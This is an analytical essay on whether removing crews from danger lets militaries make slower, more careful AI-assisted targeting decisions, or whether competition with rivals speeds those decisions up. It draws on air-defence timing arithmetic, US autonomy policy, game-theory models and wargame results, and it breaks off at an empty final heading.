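# Does removing people from danger slow AI-assisted military decisions, or does competition speed them up?

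## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, steered by software or by a person at a distance. Drones, for example, carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Armed forces have also adopted software that helps people find and choose targets. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) describes a campaign in which US forces used a range of AI tools to manage data and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

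Both developments bear on the old problem of how long to wait before shooting. Soldiers who wait may learn that an approaching aircraft is an airliner, or that a family lives in the house they are targeting, but they may be killed if they wait too long. They use the term "tactical patience" for deliberately delaying force to learn more about a target and who is near it.

The risk-removal claim, made by supporters of uncrewed weapons, is that a force can decide more slowly and carefully when its own people are out of danger. A frightened sentry has a reason to fire on weak evidence, while the operator of an empty vehicle can let the other side shoot first because only equipment is at risk. A 2018 US working paper contains a version of this argument.

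Critics answer with the competition claim that pressure to act before an opponent shortens decisions, regardless of who is in danger. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the US National Defense University, argues that rivalry rewards those who can decide at computer speed, even though humans remain legally responsible. Theorists often model the problem as a game between two rivals.

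The claims lead to different expectations about four things that an investigator can, at least in principle, observe.

| | Risk-removal claim | Competition claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Longer when no one on the firing side is in danger | Shorter when an opponent might act first, even if no one on the firing side is in danger |
| Checks before firing | More checks on each target | Fewer checks, or checks that only software makes |
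| Fire withheld | More often | Less often, because waiting gives the opponent the first move |
| Mistaken attacks | Fewer per engagement | More per engagement |

Mistaken attacks here include attacks on civilians and friendly fire, meaning attacks by a force on its own side or its allies. None of the four measures is enough to answer the question alone, because a crew can spend a long time on a decision without checking anything, and better sensors can reduce mistakes even while decisions get faster. Both claims can also be true. The CSIS paper argues that it makes economic and moral sense to pull people back from the front, and that the United States must field autonomous systems quickly because Russia is already learning from its own. Removing people may allow more time for decisions, and competition may then take that time away. The question would then be how large each effect is and under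 what conditions it occurs.

### Who or what decides

Lethal autonomous weapons have no international definition. The main American policy on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive classifies weapons largely by the human operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication.

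In a remotely piloted system, a person steers and fires from a distance. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, give the MQ-9 Reaper drone as an example because its crew controls targeting manually. In a supervised automatic mode, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe such a mode in Aegis, an air defence system on US warships. In this mode, Aegis fires at any threat that meets preset parameters, but a sailor can halt the engagement. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a similar mode.

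The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Russian V2U drone is probably the closest current example. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to strike on its own.

These categories overlap. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system includes systems under an operator's supervision, so Aegis in its automatic setting would count as one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that people routinely confuse the classes. The difference matters for questions about time because a supervisor can still change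 the outcome after the weapon has found a target. Without a supervisor, the last human decision comes earlier, at activation, and any instruction to wait has to be in the software or in the orders for its use.

An AI decision-support system sorts data, proposes targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American example. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). When the system works fast, the person can lose some of their authority in practice. Bode and Watts argue that in air defence, a rule requiring an operator to approve each attack can in effect leave them only a few seconds to veto it.

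Some in Washington therefore question the current line between weapons and decision support. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. The House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Investigations of mistaken attacks regularly use three further terms. The first is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder identifies it as friendly by answering a coded query. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. A 1991 US Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, acknowledges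 this and advises sending aircraft to look. If time is short, however, it instructs the crew that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may use its weapons. A rule might require a ship to warn an unknown aircraft by radio before firing, but waive the warning if the aircraft appears about to launch a missile.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues give the civilian example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong. Haste can make the bias worse because looking for contrary evidence takes time.

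### Decision time in air defence

Decision time is the time between first noticing a possible target and the last moment at which firing or holding fire is still a choice. Air defence is the easiest place to calculate it, because the target is coming towards the defender:

decision time = (distance at detection − distance at which the defender must fire) ÷ closing speed

Suppose a ship's radar detects an approaching object at 60 km, and the ship must fire before the object comes within 20 km. The crew has to decide in the time the object takes to travel 40 km. An aircraft closing at 309 metres per second (about 1,100 km/h) covers that distance in about 130 seconds. A missile at 900 metres per second takes about 44 seconds.

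The firing limit is well away from the ship because the defender's missile takes time to reach its target. If an interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must meet its target at least 10 km from the ship, it needs about 11 seconds to get there. The incoming missile travels another 10 km in that time, so the firing limit is 20 km. For the slower aircraft the limit would be nearer 13 km, and the crew would have about 150 seconds instead of 130. A faster target therefore shortens the distance available to the defender and also crosses it sooner.

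Late detection is just as harmful. A missile that skims the sea stays below the radar's horizon for most of its flight. If it appears at 30 km and the limit is still 20 km, the crew has 11 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time thinking. *Combat System Effectiveness Modeling to Support the Development of Anti-Air Warfare Tactics* (Hyer, Johnston and Roe, 1995) describes the sequence in which a warship matches reports from different sensors, classifies and ranks the threat, selects a weapon, points the weapon system at the target and launches. Its models represent human judgment as part of a "reaction time", a delay that also covers communication with the weapons. A time budget with invented but plausible figures shows how quickly such delays add up. Only the last entry is based on a published model, a hypothetical missile system with an 8-second reaction time in the National Academies'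 *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998).

| Step | Seconds used | Left against the aircraft | Left against the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 60 km | 0 | 130 | 44 |
| Establish a steady radar track | 10 | 120 | 34 |
| Send IFF queries and wait for a reply | 10 | 110 | 24 |
| Warn by radio and wait for an answer | 30 | 80 | none |
| Ask other ships or headquarters | 20 | 60 | none |
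| Obtain the commander's approval | 10 | 50 | none |
| Prepare and launch | 8 | 42 | none |

The crew has time to complete every step and repeat the radio warning against the aircraft, but against the missile it runs out of time while waiting for an answer on the radio. If it skips the warning and the call to headquarters, it finishes with 6 seconds to spare. The first steps a crew drops in an emergency are therefore likely to be those that involve asking somebody. The missile's speed partly makes up for this, because no airliner flies at 900 metres per second, so a good speed reading is itself a check that the target isn't one.

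Recent fighting suggests the budget is not too pessimistic. From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at vessels in the Red Sea. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that his ship could see such a missile one to two minutes before it arrived. He said he had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Presumably the crew's other work and the interceptor's flight take up most of the remaining time.

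Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, reported Commander Jeremy Robertson's account of what his crew asked before firing, which was whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach, and whether anyone was out on deck. Robertson put the whole process at 9 to 20 seconds. The two captains were recalling these times, not measuring them, and may have been timing slightly different things, but neither account leaves much time for deliberation.

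### Inherent and induced time scarcity

People making targeting decisions can be short of time because of physics, as the Red Sea captains were, or because someone has told them to hurry. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the first condition inherent scarcity and the second induced scarcity. Its example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. For induced scarcity, it cites press reports from Gaza in which Israeli officers described pressure from above to approve targets as fast as software produced them.

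A commander can change only induced scarcity at the time of the decision. A captain cannot slow an incoming missile. Better radar or a different position might have given the crew more seconds, but those choices are made in the months beforehand. A building on a target list, however, will usually still be there in the afternoon, so a commander who wants a hundred approved targets a day can ask for fifty, which gives each reviewer twice as long per target.

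Some cases fall between the two. A missile launcher on a truck may drive away, so a crew that waits could lose it. The deadline is real, but the commander must partly judge how much losing the launcher would matter. Competition makes the two kinds of case harder to distinguish. If a rival can exploit every pause, moving more slowly is a disadvantage, and an organisation may come to treat the pace it chose as unavoidable. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, reports that US commanders want AI to accelerate the sequence from detection to strike while people stay in control of it. This is evidence of what the commanders intend, but it doesn't show that any reviewer has less time, because software that takes over clerical work could equally leave more time for judgment.

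Faster software does not necessarily relieve inherent scarcity either. Amoroso and colleagues point out that somebody has to verify a machine's warning before acting on it, which may use up the time the machine saved. In the budget above, a program that cut 10 seconds from identification but needed 15 seconds of human checking would leave the crew with 5 fewer seconds. The crew could avoid that loss by trusting the program without checking it, but this would expose them to automation bias.

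### Whose danger

An uncrewed system removes only the weapon's operator from danger. Discussions of removing people from danger often conflate the operator with the troops or ships that the weapon protects and with civilians.

That benefit is considerable. When a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Nobody would send such a force to recover a drone. Removing people can also allow more time to decide. An empty vessel with nothing to protect need not fire at 20 km, because its owner can accept its loss. Its operator could hold fire for about 67 seconds instead of 44, watching the 900-metre-per-second missile all the way in.

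Removing a warship's crew gives commanders little or no extra time to decide when the ship is defending other people. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told 60 Minutes that most of the Houthi missiles and drones were aimed at merchant ships. If the American destroyers had carried no sailors, the merchant crews would still have been in danger, and the time to decide would have been about as short. American policy has long tied automatic fire to the defence of people. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets to stop sudden or massed attacks on manned bases and platforms.

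Delay often protects civilians. A drone crew thousands of kilometres away can wait for passers-by to leave a street. But if infantry on the crew's own side are under fire in that street, each minute of waiting may protect the passers-by and get a soldier killed. The crew's safety does not resolve that conflict. The risk-removal claim is therefore most plausible when an uncrewed system is watching a target that is unlikely to escape and threatens nobody in the meantime.

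## Theoretical arguments for more time and for less

### Why people under fire shoot early

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, makes the case that removing people from danger gives them more time to decide. It starts with troops under fire, who have to respond at once and have little time to find out who else is nearby. Civilians are at greater risk in such moments.

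The paper lists several ways machines could relieve the pressure. A robot can scout ahead of a patrol, so that it meets an ambush or a roadside bomb before the soldiers do. Robots can also keep troops further from the enemy, which lets the troops wait before acting. Microphones and radars can trace a bullet or a mortar shell back to its source, which makes troops less likely to fire at the wrong house. Automatic guns can shoot down incoming rockets and shells, which gives a commander time to think before responding.

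Distance from a possible threat gives soldiers more time to decide whether to fire. Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The soldiers can see it from 200 metres, and they believe they must fire before it comes within 50 metres in case it carries a bomb, so they have 10 seconds to decide. If they put a robot with a camera and a loudspeaker 300 metres up the road, and the robot can also see 200 metres, they can spot the car when it is 500 metres away from them. They then have 30 seconds, enough to order the driver to stop and see whether he brakes.

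The automatic guns help in a different way. They react to incoming mortar shells within seconds, which gives people more time to decide whether to strike back. A base commander whose guns are destroying the shells in the air does not have to bomb the mortar immediately, and can first send a drone to see whether it stands in a school yard. This works as long as the guns keep hitting the shells and don't fire on a friendly aircraft by mistake.

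The United States supported these points with examples of equipment, but gave no figures on how often troops with that equipment held their fire. It was also arguing for a policy, and ended the paper by urging governments to encourage the technology instead of banning it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot can act conservatively when the target's identity is uncertain, because it does not need to protect itself.

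Arkin also expected software to avoid scenario fulfilment, a mistake in which people under stress settle on a story about what is happening and then force new facts to fit it. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin's two arguments don't apply to the same weapons. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are safe, so they can wait, but they can still interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Only a weapon that decides by itself would be free of human psychology, and it might have a similar weakness. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that autonomous systems are brittle because they follow their instructions even in situations their designers did not foresee. A program that can label an object only as a missile or an aircraft will label a flock of birds as one or the other.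 Today's AI models are much more flexible than the software Scharre had in mind, so his warning applies most directly to weapons that run on fixed rules.

A robot's caution also depends on whoever chooses how certain it must be before it fires. They could set the threshold at 99 percent or at 60. Arkin gave good reasons to think that designers can make a robot more cautious than a frightened soldier, but an army at war might not want them to.

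### Watching takes as long as it takes

Supporters of AI decision-support systems say that software can leave more time for tactical patience by speeding up the steps before the final decision. In 2023, Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote that this claim oversimplifies targeting, because people need time throughout the process and not only at the end. They agreed that patience protects civilians and that software could help commanders gather information about civilians.

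Their clearest example is pattern of life, the military term for who comes and goes around a possible target, and when. To learn that children walk past a house at eight each morning, analysts have to watch at that time on several mornings, and a faster computer does not shorten the wait. Old footage is a poor substitute when circumstances have changed, as they had in Kabul in August 2021, when a US drone strike killed 10 civilians during the evacuation.

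A simple sum shows what software can and cannot do here:

time before a strike = time spent watching + time spent processing

Suppose a commander has 24 hours before a strike, and staff need 6 of them to search video, write up the target and estimate the damage. If staff cannot do this processing while watching the target, 18 hours remain for watching. Software that cut the processing to 1 hour would allow 23 hours of watching, as its supporters hope. The commander could instead watch for the same 18 hours and strike after 19. The commander could also cut the watching time, and the faster processing would not make up for what went unseen as a result.

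Stewart and Hinds add that officers learn partly by working through a plan themselves. Doing so helps them understand the place and the people in it, which officers who receive a finished recommendation may not. The United States was more optimistic in its working paper. It noted that software had cut the time needed to estimate collateral damage from hours or days to minutes, and argued that planners could therefore make these estimates more often. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of work. An officer may learn a good deal about a street by deciding which buildings to ask about, but learns little about it by calculating how far bomb fragments fly.

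Delay also helps civilians directly, because they can take shelter or leave after a warning only if the attacker gives them time.

### Safer soldiers and more attacks

Arkin's robot can wait when only its own survival is at risk, but not when the lives of the people it protects are. Critics also argue that governments will use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, an objection Arkin acknowledged. Attacks might then become more careful but more frequent. Suppose an army makes a mistake in 4 of every 100 attacks, and uncrewed weapons halve this rate. If the army launches 300 attacks instead of 100, mistakes rise from 4 to 6.

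The risk-removal claim is about how carefully people make each decision, so this objection does not refute it. The objection does mean that slower decisions alone would not show that civilians are safer.

### Automatic defence of empty vehicles

If armed forces intended to use uncrewed vehicles patiently, we might expect their rules to reflect it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive weapons from this review, including two kinds that a person supervises.

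| | Defence of bases and vehicles with people | Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | Required | Required |
| Permitted targets | Equipment | Equipment |
| Limited to sudden or massed attacks | Yes | No |
| Exempt under the 2012 directive | Yes | No |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The Department of Defense had previously exempted only the defence of people. The newer clause is also broader in one respect, because it doesn't require the attack to be "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defence. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst quoted in the trade publication Breaking Defense, thought this change made it easier to develop armed robots.

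American policy therefore allows fast automatic defence of vehicles with nobody aboard. Ordinary approval procedures still apply, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The exemption is also limited to systems that target equipment, although much military equipment has people inside it.

Taken literally, the risk-removal claim implies the opposite rule. If a navy can accept losing an empty boat, the boat can hold its fire until a person has looked at the target. But the navy likely has other reasons to let it fire sooner. The boat may be expensive or carry secret equipment, or it may be protecting a crewed ship behind it. An enemy could also capture the boat if they knew it would never defend itself in time.

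The clause does not affect every use of robots described in the 2018 working paper. The directive's rules cover only armed systems, according to a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023). They don't apply to an unarmed robot that scouts ahead of a patrol, which has no weapon to fire too early.

The directive's wording may change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. A new version could narrow or extend the exemption for uncrewed vehicles.

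### Why rivals hurry

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, made the best-known version of the competition claim in a series of briefings, above all *Patterns of Conflict* (1986). He described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. He argued that a side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the previous one, so the opponent keeps deciding too late.

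In this account, being faster than the opponent is what matters, so no speed can satisfy both sides. Suppose two headquarters each need 60 minutes to complete the loop. One cuts this to 30 minutes and gains an advantage. When the other does the same, the advantage disappears, and both have half the time they started with. Neither can safely go back to 60 minutes alone.

Boyd put great weight on orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they have seen. He did not think speed was enough, since a side that misunderstands the situation gains little by acting quickly. People who cite Boyd to argue for faster software sometimes leave this out.

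The economist Thomas Schelling explained how fear of being second can push two sides into a fight that neither wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called the premium on haste "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces".

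Schelling's premium on haste depends on what a first strike can destroy. Bombers parked on an open airfield create this premium even if their pilots are many miles away, while missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find reduce it, even though the submarines have crews. Similarly, a few expensive uncrewed ships in a harbour would tempt an attacker as much as crewed ships would, and their owner would have as much reason to use them early. The owner of a thousand cheap drones hidden in barns could wait, because the drones could survive a first strike. How long the owner of an uncrewed force can wait may depend more on the force's cost and hiding places than on the absence of a crew.

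Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *When Speed Kills* (2019). If machines can win a battle before people have time to respond, a government may fear a quick defeat and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Governments also find it hard to judge what a rival's software can do, and may overestimate the rival's speed.

Scharre has worried more about what happens when fast machines go wrong. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compared the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority can step in when two countries' weapons are reacting to each other.

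His 2016 paper gives a way to estimate the harm a faulty system can do, based on how dangerous its task is and how long a person takes to correct it. Suppose an automatic gun engages a new target every 5 seconds, and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to realise that the targets are friendly and stop it. The gun will have engaged about four of them, and ten guns running the same faulty software will have engaged about 40. A gun that had to wait for approval each time might make one such mistake before its operator noticed.

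A faster weapon can give a force the advantage Boyd described, acting before its opponent can adapt, and still do more harm than a slower one when it fails. A commander has to weigh that harm against the danger of being too slow, and may know much less about the harm.

### American and Chinese policy on speed

In the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

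Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt software, including a goal of having the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Adopting software faster does not necessarily mean shooting faster, so this is only indirect evidence for the claim that competition speeds up decisions. Two other instructions relate more directly to decision speed. One of the strategy's leading projects is to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Officials must also measure the "operational cycle-time" of all the leading projects and report on it monthly. This gives managers a reason to reduce it, and the published strategy contains no matching measure of mistakes or of decisions not to fire.

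Faster adoption can also affect decisions by reducing testing. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". If the department tests software less, its users will know less about the software's errors and will have to spend longer checking its output or take more of it on trust.

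The White House memorandum of June 2026 contains the core of the claim that competition speeds up decisions. It calls for faster adoption of AI and says that competitors have been using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for its use. These aims are compatible in theory, but the memorandum does not say whether speed or the other requirements should take priority when a check takes time.

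Private companies could in principle impose their own checks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Those safeguards would have kept a person involved even when a commander was in a hurry. The Pentagon's strategy requires AI service contracts to allow "any lawful use".

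Chinese policy is harder to interpret. In the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government called AI a new focus of strategic security, said states should act to prevent the risks, and wanted the UN to lead in setting rules. China's five-year plan of March 2026 has a different emphasis. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, reports that its subsection on accelerating the development of advanced combat forces covers unmanned and intelligent warfare. Janes, a defence publisher, also says the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare built around AI.

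These accounts show that China wants to build such forces quickly, but not how quickly it wants its officers to decide. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese military writers who expected combat to become too fast for human decision-makers, but these were the views of individual strategists and are now almost a decade old. An American planner cannot learn from these documents how long a Chinese commander would wait, and may prepare for the worst.

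Armed forces sometimes do not use all the speed a weapon offers. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision on whether to attack. A manufacturer's description is weak evidence of what happens in combat, and this one is three years old in a field that changes quickly. Even so, the example illustrates that a weapon's capabilities do not determine how a force will use it.

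### A game between two forces

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how the two claims can both be true. Two rival forces each choose whether to deliberate or to act fast. If both deliberate, each gets 3. If one acts fast while the other deliberates, the fast one gets 4 and the slow one gets 1. If both act fast, each gets 2. Acting fast also leads to mistakes, which lower a fast force's payoff by *c*. Each cell of the table lists force A's payoff first and force B's second.

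| | B deliberates | B acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| A acts fast | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If B deliberates, A can get 3 by deliberating or 4 − *c* by acting fast. If B acts fast, A can get 1 by deliberating or 2 − *c* by acting fast. In both cases, acting fast is better for A whenever *c* is below 1, and the same is true for B. If *c* is 0.5, both forces act fast and get 1.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both deliberated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It illustrates the competition claim because competition alone leads both forces to act fast, even though neither prefers speed for its own sake.

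Now suppose that A and B replace their crews with machines. A force that waits while its rival acts fast now loses equipment instead of people, so waiting is less costly than it was. Let *r* be the improvement, which raises the payoff from 1 to 1 + *r*. Waiting is the better reply to a fast rival if

1 + *r* > 2 − *c*, or equivalently *c* + *r* > 1

If *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, a force that waits against a fast rival gets 2, while one that also acts fast gets 1.5. The risk-removal claim is correct in this case, because removing people from danger makes it sensible to hold fire even when the other side does not.

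Against a slow rival, however, acting fast is still better. It gives 3.5 and deliberating gives 3, as before, because *r* does not affect these payoffs. The two forces therefore cannot both settle on deliberating. The game has two stable outcomes in which neither force chooses at random, and in each of them one force acts fast while the other deliberates. Each would rather be the one that acts fast, since it gets 3.5 and the other gets 2. Each therefore has a reason to convince its rival that it will act fast whatever happens, for example by handing its decisions to a machine. In this game, removing risk can slow one side down while giving both a new motive to automate.

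Either of two changes could make both forces deliberate. The error cost could rise above 1, perhaps because commanders expect to be held responsible for mistakes, or surprise could become less valuable, as Schelling recommended. If each force's machines are cheap and well hidden, a first strike destroys less, and the payoff for surprising a slow rival might fall from 4 to 3.4. Subtracting an error cost of 0.5 leaves 2.9 for acting fast against that rival, less than the 3 from deliberating. With *r* still at 1, deliberating is now better whatever the rival does.

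Repeated encounters can also encourage deliberation. Suppose the forces in the original game, without *r*, meet many times, and each deliberates until the other acts fast, then acts fast from then on. Both do at least as well by deliberating if the chance of another encounter is at least (1 − *c*)/2, which is 25 percent when *c* is 0.5. That is not a demanding condition, but each force must be able to tell whether the other has been acting fast. Satellites that can count missile launchers cannot show how long an officer looked at a screen before approving a strike.

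The game leaves out much, including the possibility that a force is slow because it is badly organised. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that a force takes into account all the harm its errors cause. If most of the harm falls on foreign civilians, or an investigation reveals it only years later, the *c* a commander acts on will be smaller than the true harm. A force might then act fast when it would have deliberated had it counted all the harm. Less testing could widen this gap, because it would make errors more common without making commanders more aware of them.

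### How saved time becomes more targets

An organisation can also use up the time that machines save without any rival forcing it to. For example, 10 people working 8 hours a day in an office, away from danger, have 4,800 minutes a day between them to review proposed targets. If they receive 80 targets a day, they can spend 60 minutes on each. If new software sends them 1,600 a day, they have 3 minutes for each.

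A list of that size is plausible, since US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of their 2026 campaign against Iran. The office would need 200 reviewers instead of 10 to spend an hour on each of the 1,600.

The software may make the review itself quicker. Suppose that 40 of the original 60 minutes per target went to clerical work, such as finding files and matching maps, and 20 went to judgment. If software cuts the clerical work to 5 minutes, reviewers with 80 targets have 55 minutes for judgment on each. If the list grows to 192 targets, they have 25 minutes for each (4,800 ÷ 192), which still leaves 20 for judgment. Beyond 192, each target gets less thought than it did before the office had the software. At 1,600 targets, the 3 minutes available for each don't cover the clerical work.

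Reviewers could respond by concentrating on the hard cases. If they spent 60 minutes on each of 40 difficult targets, they would use half their time and have about a minute and a half for each of the remaining 1,560. This may be sensible if somebody can tell in advance which cases are difficult. If the software also makes that selection, a mistake in its ranking will put a dangerous case in the group that gets the short reviews, where automation bias is likely to be worst.

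The workload example also makes the competition claim harder to prove, because the short reviews it predicts could have other causes. A commander may want a long target list to satisfy politicians or to end a campaign sooner, or may approve more targets because the software has found more. To support the competition claim, an investigator would need evidence that reviews were short because commanders feared the opponent might act first.

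### When each claim would hold

The claim that removing people from danger slows decisions holds only if danger to the operator was the main reason for haste. The target must also threaten nobody and be unlikely to escape, and commanders must let crews spend the extra time watching and checking instead of asking them for more targets.

The competition claim applies only when a real or imagined opponent can gain by acting first. The commander must also believe that this gain outweighs the harm from an error, and the slower side must be unable to make up the loss afterwards. These conditions are most likely to hold when each side has valuable forces within the other's reach. They are much less likely to hold in a campaign against an enemy that cannot strike back, so if reviewers hurry there, competition in this sense is probably not the reason.

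Researchers can rarely use real cases to test the two claims separately. The crew of a warship under attack are in danger and face an opponent who may fire first, so either could explain their haste. Drone crews in a distant base are safe, but they often have to protect troops on the ground. To measure how much each pressure matters, a researcher would have to vary one and hold the other constant, for example in a wargame where all players face the same opponent but some have crewed ships and others have uncrewed ones.

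## Wargames and controlled experiments

### A lost drone and a lost crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg presented teams with the same crisis, in which an enemy had shot down an aircraft, and varied only whether anyone was aboard. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

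In the scenario, a missile from the fictional country of Katunia brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. Three teams read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane with similar capabilities, and that all four people aboard had died.

| Number of teams that | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
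|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond. One would have moved later flights away from the border and publicly condemned the attack, and another would have sent fighters to escort the next drones. They worried about looking weak roughly as often as the other teams did, but they also joked about the lost Predator, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". By contrast, an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

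If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they read, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect would be among other officers. Lin-Greenberg uses the games mainly to learn what reasons the players gave.

The games also could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew's deaths. To do that, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario, varying whether the aircraft was a drone or a plane whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot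 had survived.

One of the crewed teams argued about whether to wait. A cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. An aviator replied that without a response, Katunia would conclude that it could shoot down Americans. The team overruled the cyber officer and recommended a strike on a single missile site. The deaths had made waiting look like weakness, which supports a version of the risk-removal claim about headquarters. But the games cannot show whether anyone decided more slowly, because every team had the same 30 minutes.

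### Days to retaliate, seconds to fire

These teams made a very different decision from whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. Leaders who have lost a drone usually have hours or days to respond. They know what the enemy hit, they can consult lawyers and allies, and they can choose a response that isn't an attack. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that "we had nobody in the drone".

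A ship's crew may have 15 seconds to respond to a radar contact, and may not know what it is. Doing nothing is also riskier for the crew than for a leader considering retaliation, because the contact may be about to hit the ship. The same officer could stay calm after losing a drone and still fire too early at an unidentified aircraft.

The players were also equally safe in both versions of the game. Lin-Greenberg varied whether colleagues had died, while the risk-removal claim is mostly about people who might die if they wait. His results are good evidence that people find it easier not to retaliate when a lost aircraft had no crew, but only indirect evidence about how long a crew will watch a target before firing.

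### More confrontations, and more shots at drones

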